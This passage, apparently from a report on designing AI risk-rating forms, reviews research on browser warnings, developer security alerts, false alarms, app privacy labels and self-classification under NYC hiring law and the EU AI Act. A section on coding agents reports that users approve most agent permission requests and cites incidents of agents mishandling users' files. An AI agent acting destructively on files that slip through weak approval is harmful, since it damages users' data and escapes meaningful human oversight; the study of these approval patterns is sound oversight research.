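| Chrome, malware | 23.5% | 13.9% |
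| Chrome, phishing | 17.9% | 31.0% |
| Chrome, certificate | 71.1% | 64.2% |

Linux users bypassed more warnings in three of these rows and fewer in the other two. Their response to malware warnings could be sensible, because little malware targets Linux, but Linux doesn't protect them from phishing. Use of experimental browser versions, the other sign of skill, gave equally mixed results. People with Chrome's most experimental version clicked through 54.8% of malware warnings, compared with 23.2% for the standard version. In Firefox, the two groups had almost identical rates. Akhawe and Felt did not check whether either sign indicates skill.

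The smaller studies give mixed evidence on whether technical experience makes people more likely to ignore warnings. Among Egelman's Internet Explorer users, those with more technical experience tended to ignore the warnings more, but all the Firefox users obeyed them. In interviews that Akhawe and Felt cite, advanced users said they would not bypass a certificate warning on a bank's website, while novices said they would. The designer of an AI safety tool shouldn't assume that technical expertise will lead engineers either to heed a rating or to ignore it.

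### Informing people, steering them or removing the choice

The argument for informing people is that they often have information the browser lacks. A programmer who opens a test website on her own computer may know why its certificate is invalid. An informed user could continue after a false alarm and leave during an attack, while steering pushes people away from the site in both cases. Mozilla quotes a participant who said "I'm not frustrated, I'm enlightened" about a fuller explanation.

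One argument for steering users away from a site is that they decide quickly. Chrome users made half of their decisions about certificate warnings within 2.1 seconds, too little time to learn how network attacks work. Even an expert often can't distinguish a faulty website from an attack, and wrongly leaving a site is safer than wrongly continuing. Felt and colleagues also hoped that low click-through rates would push website owners to fix their certificates. But this approach inconveniences users for the owners' mistakes.

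Removing the choice protects even people who would ignore any warning. Browsers already do this when an attack is certain, and Sunshine and colleagues favoured blocking unsafe connections and removing warnings from harmless situations. But if a browser blocks a legitimate website by mistake, the user may switch to a browser with weaker protection. *How Johnny Experiences Phishing Warnings* (Pham, 2025) treats warnings as a complement to automatic detection, for cases that the software cannot resolve. Better detection could reduce the number of decisions people face. *Google Hardens Chrome Against ClickFix Attacks, Insecure HTTP Connections* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google now runs its Gemini model on its servers to analyse possible scams.

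When Mozilla redesigned Firefox's certificate warnings, it encouraged users to make the safe choice but still let them continue. The safe button is blue and includes the word "Recommended", and the text says that the cause may be a misconfigured website. In a survey, between 22% and 50% fewer people said they would try to ignore the new warning than the old one. The survey measured only intentions, and Mozilla's live test showed only that the new warnings didn't significantly reduce people's use of Firefox.

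No single explanation is likely to help everyone. *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings* (Malkin and Egelman, 2018) surveyed more than 6,000 people who had just seen a real warning. They obeyed or ignored it for varied reasons that depended on the situation, and no one failure, such as habituation, dominated.

The right approach seems to depend on what the designer knows. Blocking users makes sense when the danger is certain, and steering them away makes sense when the danger is uncertain but they lose little by leaving. When the decision depends on facts that only the user knows, the designer has to inform the user.

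Chrome's latest changes steer people away from insecure connections while limiting how often the browser interrupts them. Since October 2026, Chrome has by default asked users for permission before opening a public website without HTTPS, as DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) announced in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections*. Thompson, Acer and colleagues (2025), in *HTTPS by default*, explain that Chrome doesn't keep warning people about insecure sites they visit regularly. In their trial, the median user saw fewer than one of these warnings a week.

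A warning can also put pressure on website owners when there is no attack. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) states that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will show a full-page warning for certificates that depend on a type of cryptographic key Google wants to retire. A user who sees that warning will probably be visiting a website whose owner missed the deadline.

### Explanations written by language models

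Felt and colleagues suggested making warnings more specific to the situation. Nobody can write an explanation by hand for every new phishing site as it appears, so *Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (2025) proposes using a language model to write them.

Cau, Desolda and colleagues tested explanations in phishing warnings with 750 people in *Can Large Language Models Improve Phishing Defense?* (2025). They compared explanations by two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, with ones written by people. Some explanations named a suspicious feature of the website, while others described what would have to be different for the site to seem safe. The models' explanations protected people about as well as the handwritten ones. This suggests that a model can write the explanations instead of a person, but comparing explanations with each other can't show how much they help. In an earlier survey of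 150 people, Desolda, Aneke and colleagues found that most of their explanations were understandable and had some potential to keep people off malicious sites, but that trust in the warnings needed more attention.

An explanation can also make people too confident. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about whom or what to trust. With a model's explanations, their accuracy rose by 29% and their confidence by 25%. That is a good result if the explanations are right. *Grounded but Misleading* (2026) examines whether readers still find an explanation trustworthy when it cites real evidence but plays down the danger.

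Errors in explanations may matter more for AI safety than for browsing. In *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025), experts rated 90% of a sample of model-written explanations correct and sufficient, 8% partly correct or vague, and about 2% wrong. The model correctly called one page malicious but described it as possible phishing, when the page was trying to download harmful software. A browser user who believed this explanation would still be right to leave the page, but an engineer who relied on a similarly mistaken explanation to repair an AI system could spend a week fixing the wrong part.

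### Ratings without a safe button

Chrome's designers could make the button for leaving the page blue because they knew that leaving was usually safe and caused little inconvenience. Some results of an AI risk form allow the same approach. If the engineer with the CV-sorting software hasn't run a required test, the form can make "Run the test" the prominent button and put "Continue anyway" behind another step. If her answers show that the law bans the system, the company can remove the option to release it.

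Often, no option is clearly safe. Suppose the form returns "high" for hiring software because the software gives low scores to applicants with gaps in their employment. The engineer could stop the software from using employment dates, but it might then penalise the same people for having fewer years of experience. She could require recruiters to review every rejection, but they may approve the software's decisions without questioning them. She could delay the release, but the version already in use may treat these applicants even worse. The designer of the form doesn't know which option is best, so the form shouldn't highlight one as the recommended choice.

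In such cases the engineer has to understand three things about the result, which closely match Felt's three measures of comprehension. She needs to know what causes the harm (the low scores for employment gaps), who is at risk (applicants who were ill or caring for children, for example), and how the rating could be wrong (perhaps she guessed how many applicants have such gaps). She can't learn any of this from the word "high". She also has more than two seconds to read the result page, so it can be longer and more technical than a browser warning.

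Steering has another weakness when the rating depends on the user's own answers. An engineer who wants to release her software can change "likely" to "unlikely" to lower the rating, just as the CVSS rater chose an answer to force a low score. The company's records would then show a "medium" rating and perfect adherence, unless the form also keeps her original answers.

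## How developers respond to warnings in their own work

A developer who sees a warning about her own code has to change the code, while a browser user can leave the page and usually loses little. A careless change can stop the program from working. But the developer can also get better help than the browser user, because a tool can point to the exact line that caused the problem and often suggest a replacement.

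### Advice from a cryptography library

Programmers rarely write encryption code from scratch. They use a library, a collection of ready-made functions, and many libraries still offer old, breakable methods next to the good ones. Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues (2018), in *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too*, modified PyCrypto, a widely used library for the Python language, so that it printed advice whenever a program used a weak method. The advice appeared in the console, the text window where developers see a program's output. It had seven parts:

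1. a flashing red warning sign
2. the cause, for example that the program used the weak encryption algorithm RC4
3. the file and line number, with the code in question
4. the possible consequences, such as disclosure of the data
5. secure code to use instead
6. instructions for switching this warning off
7. links to background information

The researchers sent 38,533 emails to people who had contributed to public Python projects, and didn't mention security. Participants imagined that they were writing an app for volunteers who collect sensitive evidence in dangerous places. They had to create and store an encryption key, and to encrypt some text. Some worked with the ordinary library and others with the modified one. The table counts the solutions that at first contained a weakness the modified library could detect:

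| | Insecure at first | Later made secure |
|---|---|---|
| With advice | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| Without advice | 22 | 1 (5%) |

The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The 73% is much less certain, because with 11 cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 94%. Gorski and colleagues describe it as the share of participants, but it is the share of solutions, so a developer who saw advice in both tasks would count twice.

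Only 53 of the 177 people who began the tasks provided valid results. Dropout was higher with the modified library (90 of 115) than with the ordinary one (34 of 62), but only five of those 90 had seen any advice, so the advice can't explain most of the dropout. If all five left their code insecure, the success rate falls to 8 of 16. The participants were also unpaid volunteers with an average of almost 16 years' experience as developers, and were probably more willing than most to fix a problem in an imaginary app.

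The advice didn't significantly change how participants rated the library's usability, though the survey may not have been sensitive enough to detect a change. Participants who used the ordinary library, and so never saw the new advice, agreed slightly more than the others that the security warnings in the console had helped them.

The advice was unusually easy to follow because it had no false alarms by construction. A program either uses RC4 or it doesn't, and the researchers counted a warning as correct even if the developer had chosen RC4 on purpose to communicate with an old system. This certainty came with narrow coverage, and half of the insecure solutions written with the modified library triggered no advice. A developer who sees no warning may well conclude that her code is safe.

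Each warning also came with a ready fix. Developers copied the sample code in only three of the eight successful cases. In the other five, they switched to the recommended algorithm but used a different secure mode. In at least two of those five, they apparently did so because they couldn't get the sample code to work. Naming a safe alternative may have helped as much as supplying the code. The experiment didn't include a warning without a fix, so it can't show how much the fix contributed.

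### What professional developers asked for

The 2018 message followed guidelines for warning ordinary computer users. Two years later, Gorski, Acar and colleagues reported in *Listen to Developers!* what 25 professional developers wanted instead. The developers, all men from the Cologne area, met in four focus groups, where they listed what a cryptography warning should contain and sketched their own.

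The developers' sketches of warnings were short. All 23 people who drew one included a title that named the problem, and most added colour, the location in the code, a link to further information and a label such as "WARNING". They wanted the name of the algorithm and the exact line, preferably clickable, although guidelines for end-user warnings recommend avoiding technical terms. The researchers concluded that only two of the six goals in those guidelines apply directly to developers: be concise and accurate, and keep the layout consistent.

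Most participants in the groups thought the 2018 warning was far too long for a console. They also objected to its red color, which developers associate with errors that stop a program, and expected yellow or orange. The same text seemed fine to them in a code editor, where details can stay hidden until someone hovers over the problem, or in a report that they read afterwards. An AI safety tool could show one line in the console and put the full explanation in a report.

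The developers were surprisingly unenthusiastic about warnings that suggest a fix. Twelve were neutral or critical about suggesting an alternative, and only six put one in their sketch. They argued that a library can't determine why somebody chose a weak method, so its suggestion may not fit. The experiment's participants were writing new code with no old systems to support, which may explain why its results seem to contradict this view. The focus groups also measured opinions, not behavior. The message they found too long had persuaded developers to fix their code in 8 of 11 cases, though those developers saw it only once or twice. One focus group member had a project that produced a couple of thousand warnings and didn't want a page of text for each.

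### Why developers abandon code checkers

Static analysis tools examine code for errors without running it. Unlike the modified PyCrypto, they check for many types of problem, and their warnings are often guesses. For *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (2013), Johnson, Song and colleagues interviewed 20 developers. All thought the tools were worth using, but most had trouble with the tools' output, and all but one had trouble understanding the results. One developer said that sifting through so many warnings made him think "ehhh forget this". Another read that a piece of his code was bad practice but still wanted to know why, and what he should have written.

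False alarms remain the main complaint. Over two-thirds of the papers reviewed in *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026) mention them, nearly twice as many as mention the next most common problem, poor output.

Even a correct warning can leave a developer unsure what to do. Smith and colleagues gave ten developers a security analyser and watched them work through its findings. According to Dark Reading's *What Drives A Developer To Use Security Tools*, the tool suggested several fixes for a problem but didn't explain enough about the pros and cons of each, so the developers found it hard to choose. It also didn't connect notifications with the same underlying cause.

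*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* describes three failed attempts to introduce an analyser called FindBugs at the company. In 2006 Google put the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited because it wasn't part of their normal work. In 2009 hundreds of engineers spent a week on the warnings. They reviewed 3,954 and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed only 16%. Many of the bugs were real but didn't matter enough to fix. The third attempt put the warnings into code review, the stage at which a colleague checks a change before it becomes part of the product. Engineers lost confidence in the warnings because of false alarms, and Google ended this attempt in 2011.

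Google then redefined a false alarm as an "effective false positive", meaning any finding on which the developer took no positive action, even if the finding was correct. One checker, for example, flagged calls to a function that accepted only one type of placeholder. About once a week a developer complained that the checker was wrong, although it was right every time. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the message to state the rule directly. Under Google's definition, the PyCrypto advice would have produced effective false positives for anyone who had to keep RC4.

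Google's later system succeeded with strict rules for its checks. A check must be easy to understand and fix, and must never block correct code, before it may stop a program from being built. Checks that appear during code review may have up to 10% effective false positives. Reviewers can click "Please fix" or "Not useful", and Google disables a check that draws too many complaints until its author improves it. In early 2018, reviewers clicked "Please fix" more than 5,000 times a day and "Not useful" about 250 times.

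Timing also seems to matter. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, 2019) reaches a similar conclusion, crediting prompt reports during code review with high fix rates. Like Google's dashboard users, an engineer who gets an AI safety rating the day before a release receives the finding separately from the work it concerns.

### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

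Suppose a tool checks 1,000 changes to an AI product, of which 20 are unsafe. It catches 90% of the unsafe changes and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Of the 67 alarms, 18 (27%) are real, so an engineer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right almost three times out of four. The tool wrongly flags only 5% of safe changes, but safe changes outnumber unsafe ones 49 to 1. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, the team spends about 34 hours on them, including more than 24 on safe changes.

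To meet Google's 10% limit, the tool could raise at most two false alarms alongside its 18 correct ones. It would have to flag only about 0.2% of safe changes, 25 times fewer than it does now.

"False-alarm rate" can mean either the share of safe changes that trigger an alarm (5% in the example) or the share of alarms that are wrong (73%). *Memoir* (2026) reports that security analysers' false-alarm rates often exceed 50% on real projects, apparently meaning the share of alarms that are wrong. A vendor could advertise the tool in the example as having a 5% false-alarm rate, even though 73% of the alarms its users see would be wrong.

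The share of alarms that are real also depends on how common unsafe changes are. If 200 of the 1,000 changes were unsafe, the same tool would raise 180 real alarms and 40 false ones, so 82% of its alarms would be real. Benchmarks usually contain many deliberate flaws, so tools look more precise on them than they will in daily use.

Language models can now filter alarms before developers see them. On a standard benchmark, *QASecClaw* (2026) cut an analyser's false alarms from 560 to 64 and raised the share of alarms that were real from 69.5% to 95.1%. These figures imply that the filter also removed roughly 30 of nearly 1,280 real findings. If it worked equally well in the example, the 49 false alarms would fall to about six, and the tool would still catch 17 or 18 of the unsafe changes. About three in four alarms would then be real, which is a large improvement but still does not meet Google's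 limit.

A survey of Microsoft developers, summarised in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), found them willing to miss some problems in return for far fewer false alarms. This is sensible for ordinary bugs. For an AI failure that could injure somebody, a company may prefer the extra alarms, but it should then pay a specialist to sort them instead of sending all 67 to the engineers.

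### Habituation

People also stop noticing warnings that are correct. Vance, Anderson and colleagues used brain scans and eye tracking to study this habituation in people who saw security warnings repeatedly over a five-day working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly between days, but it fell more slowly when the warning's appearance kept changing. In a three-week field experiment with permission requests on phones, people heeded the requests less over time, but those who saw changing designs did so for longer. A gap between warnings seems to help too. Gorski and colleagues cite the brain-imaging work and a field study of Chrome as evidence that the risk of habituation decreases after a week.

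Habituation is different from the distrust that false alarms cause. Changing a warning's look helps when the warning is usually right and people have stopped reading it. But a developer who has investigated 49 false alarms has good reason to distrust the tool, and a new colour won't change that. Reducing her distrust requires reducing the number of false alarms.

Google's engineers ignored warnings from the C++ compiler, so the compiler team fixed every existing case of a problem and then made any new case an error that stopped the build, which engineers couldn't ignore. This approach works only for checks that are almost never wrong, which rules out most AI safety tests.

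An AI risk form would probably benefit most from varying its content. The form could show what has changed since the last release and ask only about that. The engineer would then see a different page each time because the release had changed, and would have fewer old answers to paste.

### Approving the actions of coding agents

AI systems now write much of the code that developers used to write, but developers still need security knowledge. Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, gave 159 developers a web programming task and asked them to pay attention to security. Some used the free version of Google's Gemini, some used the paid version and some used no AI. The groups didn't differ significantly in how secure their code was, but developers with more programming experience wrote more secure code. The researchers designed the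 study to detect medium-sized differences, so it could have missed small ones.

Coding agents take actions such as running commands, changing files or connecting to outside services, and many ask the developer for permission first. These requests resemble browser warnings but are far more frequent, and a developer may see dozens in a day.

Developers vary in how carefully they read permission requests from AI agents. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Almost half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the true share may be higher. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which they said defeated the purpose of working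 faster. But about three-quarters of respondents said they looked more closely when a request would let an agent write or delete something or gain extra privileges.

Usage data suggest less scrutiny than the survey does. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

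This decline looks like habituation within a single session, though the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, and people might be more careful with their employer's data. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Even so, the refusal rate of 13.6% is so low that these factors would need large effects to account for it.

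Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily review its actions closely before approving them. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% did, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

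Developers who knew of the dangers weren't more cautious either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported approving most types of action without close review more often than other developers did. These are self-reports collected at one time, so they can't show that knowing about incidents makes developers careless. But they give a company little reason to expect that teaching its engineers about incidents will make them read risk forms more closely.

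The information shown in a request may matter more. Developers who habitually compared the old and new versions of a file were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without scrutiny, perhaps because the comparison gave them something concrete to check. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents in which agents mishandled files. In 80 of them the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. The reports can't show how often such requests end well, because people file them only when something goes wrong.

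Experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Plans give people more to disagree with than single commands do, so the difference doesn't only reflect how closely users are paying attention. Still, a company that wants its engineers to think about what they approve would probably do better to ask them about a few substantial choices than about every small step.

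Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. The same caution applies to a risk form that offers an engineer's earlier answers as defaults.

### When an AI safety finding can offer a fix

Developers act more often on warnings they can understand and fix. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* describes a study of 30 open-source Java projects that found a strong correlation between how much usable context a warning gave and how often developers fixed the problem. Part of this correlation may exist because simple problems are easier both to explain and to fix. Google's experience also supports the pattern, since developers there applied about 3,000 automatic fixes a day during code review.

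Some AI safety findings resemble the use of RC4. The tool can identify the problem with certainty, the remedy is a known change, and a second check can confirm that it worked. Others have no such remedy:

| Finding | What the tool can offer |
|---|---|
| A chatbot doesn't inform users that they are talking to AI | The missing notice, ready to insert |
| The software keeps applicants' CVs in its error logs | A code change that removes them |
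| The model gives dangerous advice in 2% of test conversations | The conversations, and several possible remedies |
| Applicants with employment gaps get low scores | Pairs of CVs that differ only in the gap, and a specialist's name |

In the last two rows, the cause may lie in the model's training, its instructions, the data or the way the customer uses the product. No single line of code is at fault. A suggested fix, such as stricter instructions, may also make the model refuse harmless questions. The tool should then list the options with the advantages and drawbacks of each, which the developers in Smith's study found lacking in their security analyser. It can also show the exact inputs that produced the bad result, which are the nearest equivalent to a line number.

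Confirming a repair is also harder with AI models. When a developer replaces RC4, the warning disappears because its cause is gone. But suppose a model gave dangerous advice in 10 of 500 test conversations, and in 6 of 500 after the engineer rewrote its instructions. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. If the tool then turned the finding from red to green, she might wrongly conclude that the repair had worked. The tool should require more tests, including new conversations that she didn't use while making the repair.

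Companies often judge a check by its fix rate, the share of its findings that lead to a change in the code. *Long term static analysis rule quality monitoring using true negatives*, from Amazon, explains that when developers often ignore a rule, either it raises many false alarms or they can't act on its findings. Google disables such checks until someone improves them, which is reasonable for code style. Under the same policy, an AI safety tool would keep a reminder about a missing notice but could lose a finding about employment gaps, because engineers can't fix it quickly. A company can avoid this by excluding findings without a ready fix from the fix rate and sending them to a named person with the time and authority to deal with them.

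## What changes when developers rate their own systems

Ignoring security advice can be a sensible decision. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, compared the time ordinary computer users spend following such advice with the losses it prevents. He put phishing losses in the US at $60 million a year, or about 33 cents for each of the 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage, people earn 33 cents in less than three minutes. If learning to recognise fake web addresses takes longer than that each year, the time is worth more than the money lost to phishing. Banks also refunded most of the stolen money, so many users had no direct loss to prevent.

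Herley's general rule is that advice does more good than harm only if

cost of the effort < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours recovering, even advice that prevented every attack would save time overall only if following it took each user less than one second a day. People who write security advice tend to describe what happens to a victim, while users notice that usually nothing happens. By Herley's figures, phishing caught 0.37% of users a year, so a victim's loss was about 270 times the average user's.

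The argument mostly holds up. The 33-cent figure leaves out the time victims spend cleaning up, but even 10 hours per victim would add only about two minutes a year for the average user. Herley was less convincing on browser warnings. He found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone and treated practically all such warnings as false alarms, but the later warnings in Syria were apparently real. He wrote that much of the advice, perhaps most, was beneficial, but that the people giving it treated users' time as free.

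### Who pays and who gets hurt

A developer who rates her own product also weighs effort against benefit, but most of the benefit goes to other people. Compare a browser user with the engineer whose company sells CV-sorting software:

| | User who sees a browser warning | Engineer who rates her own software |
|---|---|---|
| Who suffers if the danger is real | Mostly the user or the user's bank | Mostly job applicants |
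| Who pays for caution | The user, with some time or a page left unread | The engineer and her employer, with extra work or a late release |
| Who sees the answer | Usually nobody who will judge the user by it | Her manager, and perhaps customers and regulators |
| Who can change the rule | The browser's maker | Sometimes her own team, as with LightSC's editable tables |

Browser users who ignore security advice mostly risk their own money, though they can also hurt others, for example when criminals use an infected computer to send spam. According to Herley, these users come out ahead as a group. If the engineer rates her software too low, she and her employer avoid the extra work, while the applicants bear the harm. Her choice can be as rational as the browser user's and still leave people worse off overall.

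Employees also have a limited amount of effort for following rules, which Beautement and colleagues called a "compliance budget". Herley cites their finding that staff routinely ignored requirements such as encrypting sensitive data on laptops. Filling in an AI risk form uses the same budget as an engineer's security training and expense claims.

### When a false rating pays

In the simplest model, a company gains by under-rating a system when

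saving > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose, for illustration, that an honest "high" rating would cost a company 100,000 euros in testing, paperwork and delay. If the chance of detection is 5% and the penalty is one million euros, the expected penalty is 50,000 euros, so under-rating saves the company 50,000 euros on average. The saving would disappear if the chance of detection reached 10% or the penalty reached two million euros. After detection, the company would probably also have to do the skipped work, which would lower the average saving to 45,000 euros and the break-even chance of detection to about 9%.

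Penalties vary widely. Under New York City's law on hiring algorithms, they start at $500 for a first violation, according to *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026). An employer who saves more than $500 by skipping an audit would still save money after paying the first penalty, even if detection is certain, though penalties rise for later violations.

Under the EU's AI Act, fines for breaking the rules on high-risk systems can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is whichever is lower. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended the lower limit to somewhat larger firms. A company with a turnover of 10 million euros could be fined at most 300,000 euros, so with a 5% chance of detection its expected fine would be at most 15,000 euros.

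The model leaves out several deterrents to under-rating. Many engineers take pride in safe products and would refuse to enter an answer they knew to be false. Victims might sue, and a scandal could cost a company more than any fine. The model also leaves out timing, which makes under-rating more attractive. The saving is immediate, but the penalty may come years later, when the engineer who met the deadline may have changed jobs.

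The model also assumes that she knows the right rating. More often, she would be unsure whether a harm is "likely" or "unlikely", and a deadline could tip her towards "unlikely" without her feeling dishonest.

There is some evidence that incentives affect how well companies protect other people. *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (2017) cites a study in which Bonneau and Preibusch found that websites storing payment details had appropriate password security. Content websites, which had little to lose from a breach, had the worst practices.

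### Privacy labels on apps

App developers have publicly described how their own apps use data since December 2020, when Apple introduced privacy labels in its App Store. Google followed with a version for Android apps in 2022. A label lists the types of data an app collects and what the developer uses them for. Developers fill it in by hand, and *The Design of the User Interfaces for Privacy Enhancements for Android* (2021) points out that nothing connects it directly to the app's code.

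Many labels look wrong. *Honesty is the Best Policy* (2023) describes an analysis of 1,759 iPhone apps. Of the apps labelled as collecting no data, 80% contained at least one tracker library, which is ready-made code for following what users do. Some of these labels may still be accurate, because Apple counts data as collected only if it leaves the device, and an app can contain a library without using all its functions. A wrong label isn't necessarily concealment either, since the developer may not know what somebody else's code sends.

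Interviews suggest that many of the errors are honest mistakes. *Data Safety vs. App Privacy* (2023) summarises a study of 12 iPhone developers who struggled with the labels, so the researchers recommended new definitions, more documentation and automatic checks. *Honesty is the Best Policy* reports that misunderstandings were common in such interviews. Developers left out whole types of data, failed to report that data was linked to a person, and overlooked what third parties did with it.

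All these mistakes make an app look better than it is, even if nobody intended that. On a form where an empty box means "we don't collect this", forgetting something has the same effect as hiding it. An AI risk form should therefore require developers to answer each question "yes" or "no" instead of treating a blank as "no".

Very few developers created labels voluntarily, and a 66-week study found that those who had to supply one before they could update their app probably under-reported. Some may have been hiding something, while others may just have picked the quickest answer so they could release the update.

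*Matcha* (2024) treats inaccurate labels as a usability problem. It presents a plugin for Android developers' programming software that helps them produce the label while leaving them in charge of the answers. The plugin should help developers who have forgotten what data their app collects, but it probably does little about those who don't want to disclose it.

### New York's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, forbids employers to use an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary that includes an "impact ratio" for each race and gender category. This ratio is the category's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any category. For example, if a tool recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75.

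*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits linked to New York City's law appeared in the law's first six months. That is very few for a city that size, but it doesn't show how many employers broke the law. Some employers don't use the hiring tools it covers. Others may have published audits that researchers didn't find, ignored the law, or never heard of it.

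Employers can also decide that the law doesn't cover them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) quotes the law's wording, which covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. An employer whose recruiters glance at every application could conclude that its scoring software does neither. It doesn't have to publish this conclusion, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer decided the law didn't apply or violated it. Employers with bad impact ratios have the most reason to decide they aren't covered, because a published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

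Even the published audits can be done in more than one way. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the rules don't specify whether an auditor should test the tool alone or the whole decision process around it. Recruiters may correct some of the tool's bias or add their own, so the two approaches can produce different ratios, and an employer could choose the one with the more favorable result.

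### Exempting your own system from the AI Act

The AI Act makes some of these private decisions visible. A company that claims one of the Article 6(3) exceptions decides for itself that the high-risk requirements don't apply, so it has a reason to judge its own system leniently. But it must register itself and the system in an EU database before putting the system on the market, according to the European Commission's *Article 49* page.

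The Commission tried to abolish this duty in the 2026 amendment but failed, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The amendment did shorten the database entry. A company must still state the system's intended purpose and which exception it relies on, as the European Commission's *Annex VIII* page shows. It no longer has to list the countries where it sells the system or give "a short summary of the grounds" for the decision, which the original text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, required.

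The company must still write down its full assessment, which the authorities can request. But a rejected applicant who looks up the hiring software can see which exception the company claimed, but not why. For systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control, only the Commission and national authorities can read the entry, and it doesn't have to name the exception.

As of December 2026, the Act's classification rules, including Article 6(3), have been postponed to December 2027, but the part that contains the registration duty has not. Companies probably have nothing to register until the rules apply, because the duty is to register a decision made under Article 6(3).

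The duty to register also has a gap, because it applies only if a company accepts that its system belongs to a listed use and then claims an exception. If the engineer answers earlier in the decision tree that her software isn't an AI system, or isn't meant for recruitment, the company registers nothing. An honest claim to an exception is therefore easier to find than a false claim that the system isn't on the list.

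Under the Act, authorities can evaluate a system that a company has exempted, reclassify it and order corrections, according to the European Commission's *Article 80* page. A company that made an honest mistake faces a fine if it doesn't fix it, but one that misclassified its system "in order to circumvent" the requirements, as myctrl.tools' *Article 80.7* words it, faces a fine for the misclassification itself. Proving that intent would be difficult without a record of how the company chose its classification.

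For now, the chance of detection may be well below 5% in some countries. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. However, Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) explains that a country can use these powers only once it has set up its authority.

### What asking about safety can change

A developer who neglects safety may not have weighed costs and benefits at all. Naiakshina and colleagues asked programmers to write code that stores users' passwords. The secure way is to store a scrambled version that a thief can't easily turn back into the password. According to the summary in *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), only 10% of the students who received no hint about security attempted a secure solution, compared with 70% of those told to consider it.

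Students who had received no hint said they would have stored the passwords securely in a commercial product. Naiakshina and colleagues therefore ran a field study with freelance developers, who also didn't consider security unless someone prompted them. This is encouraging for risk forms, because a question may lead developers to change the product before anyone has calculated a rating. An engineer who has to say whether her software treats employment gaps fairly may test this for the first time.

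However, prompting didn't give the programmers knowledge they lacked. Both students and freelancers had misconceptions about secure storage, and the freelancers had a wider range of them. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* found that developers who stored passwords insecurely believed they were following best practice. A larger penalty would not have helped these developers, since they didn't know anything was wrong. Secure storage also had little downside for the participants, whereas an honest answer about an AI system can delay its release.

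Some developers look for weaknesses in their own products. LightSC's users enjoyed finding design changes that would raise their security class. In the contest for small Polish companies, the team with the unmanned boat said comparing a secured and an unsecured version helped it understand which protections it needed. According to Shrestha and colleagues, the other two teams also tried out different protections, one on a system for managing autonomous vehicles and the other on radio tags. But no release or legal duty depended on the class, and the contest asked for a report on the business value of security classes, not for the best class.

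Raters with nothing at stake don't seem to favour low ratings. In the CVSS follow-up, they raised about as many ratings as they lowered. Some engineers who tried the AI Act decision tree rated their systems too high because they judged the systems by how somebody might misuse them.

The direction of errors does not always distinguish gaming from honest mistakes. Gamed answers should err in only one direction, but the privacy labels show that forgetful developers' answers do too. An answer that becomes more favourable after the engineer has seen the result is a better sign of gaming, though she may have had a good reason to reconsider. Measuring how much a motive shifts ratings would require an experiment that gives only some raters the motive.

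### Making false ratings harder

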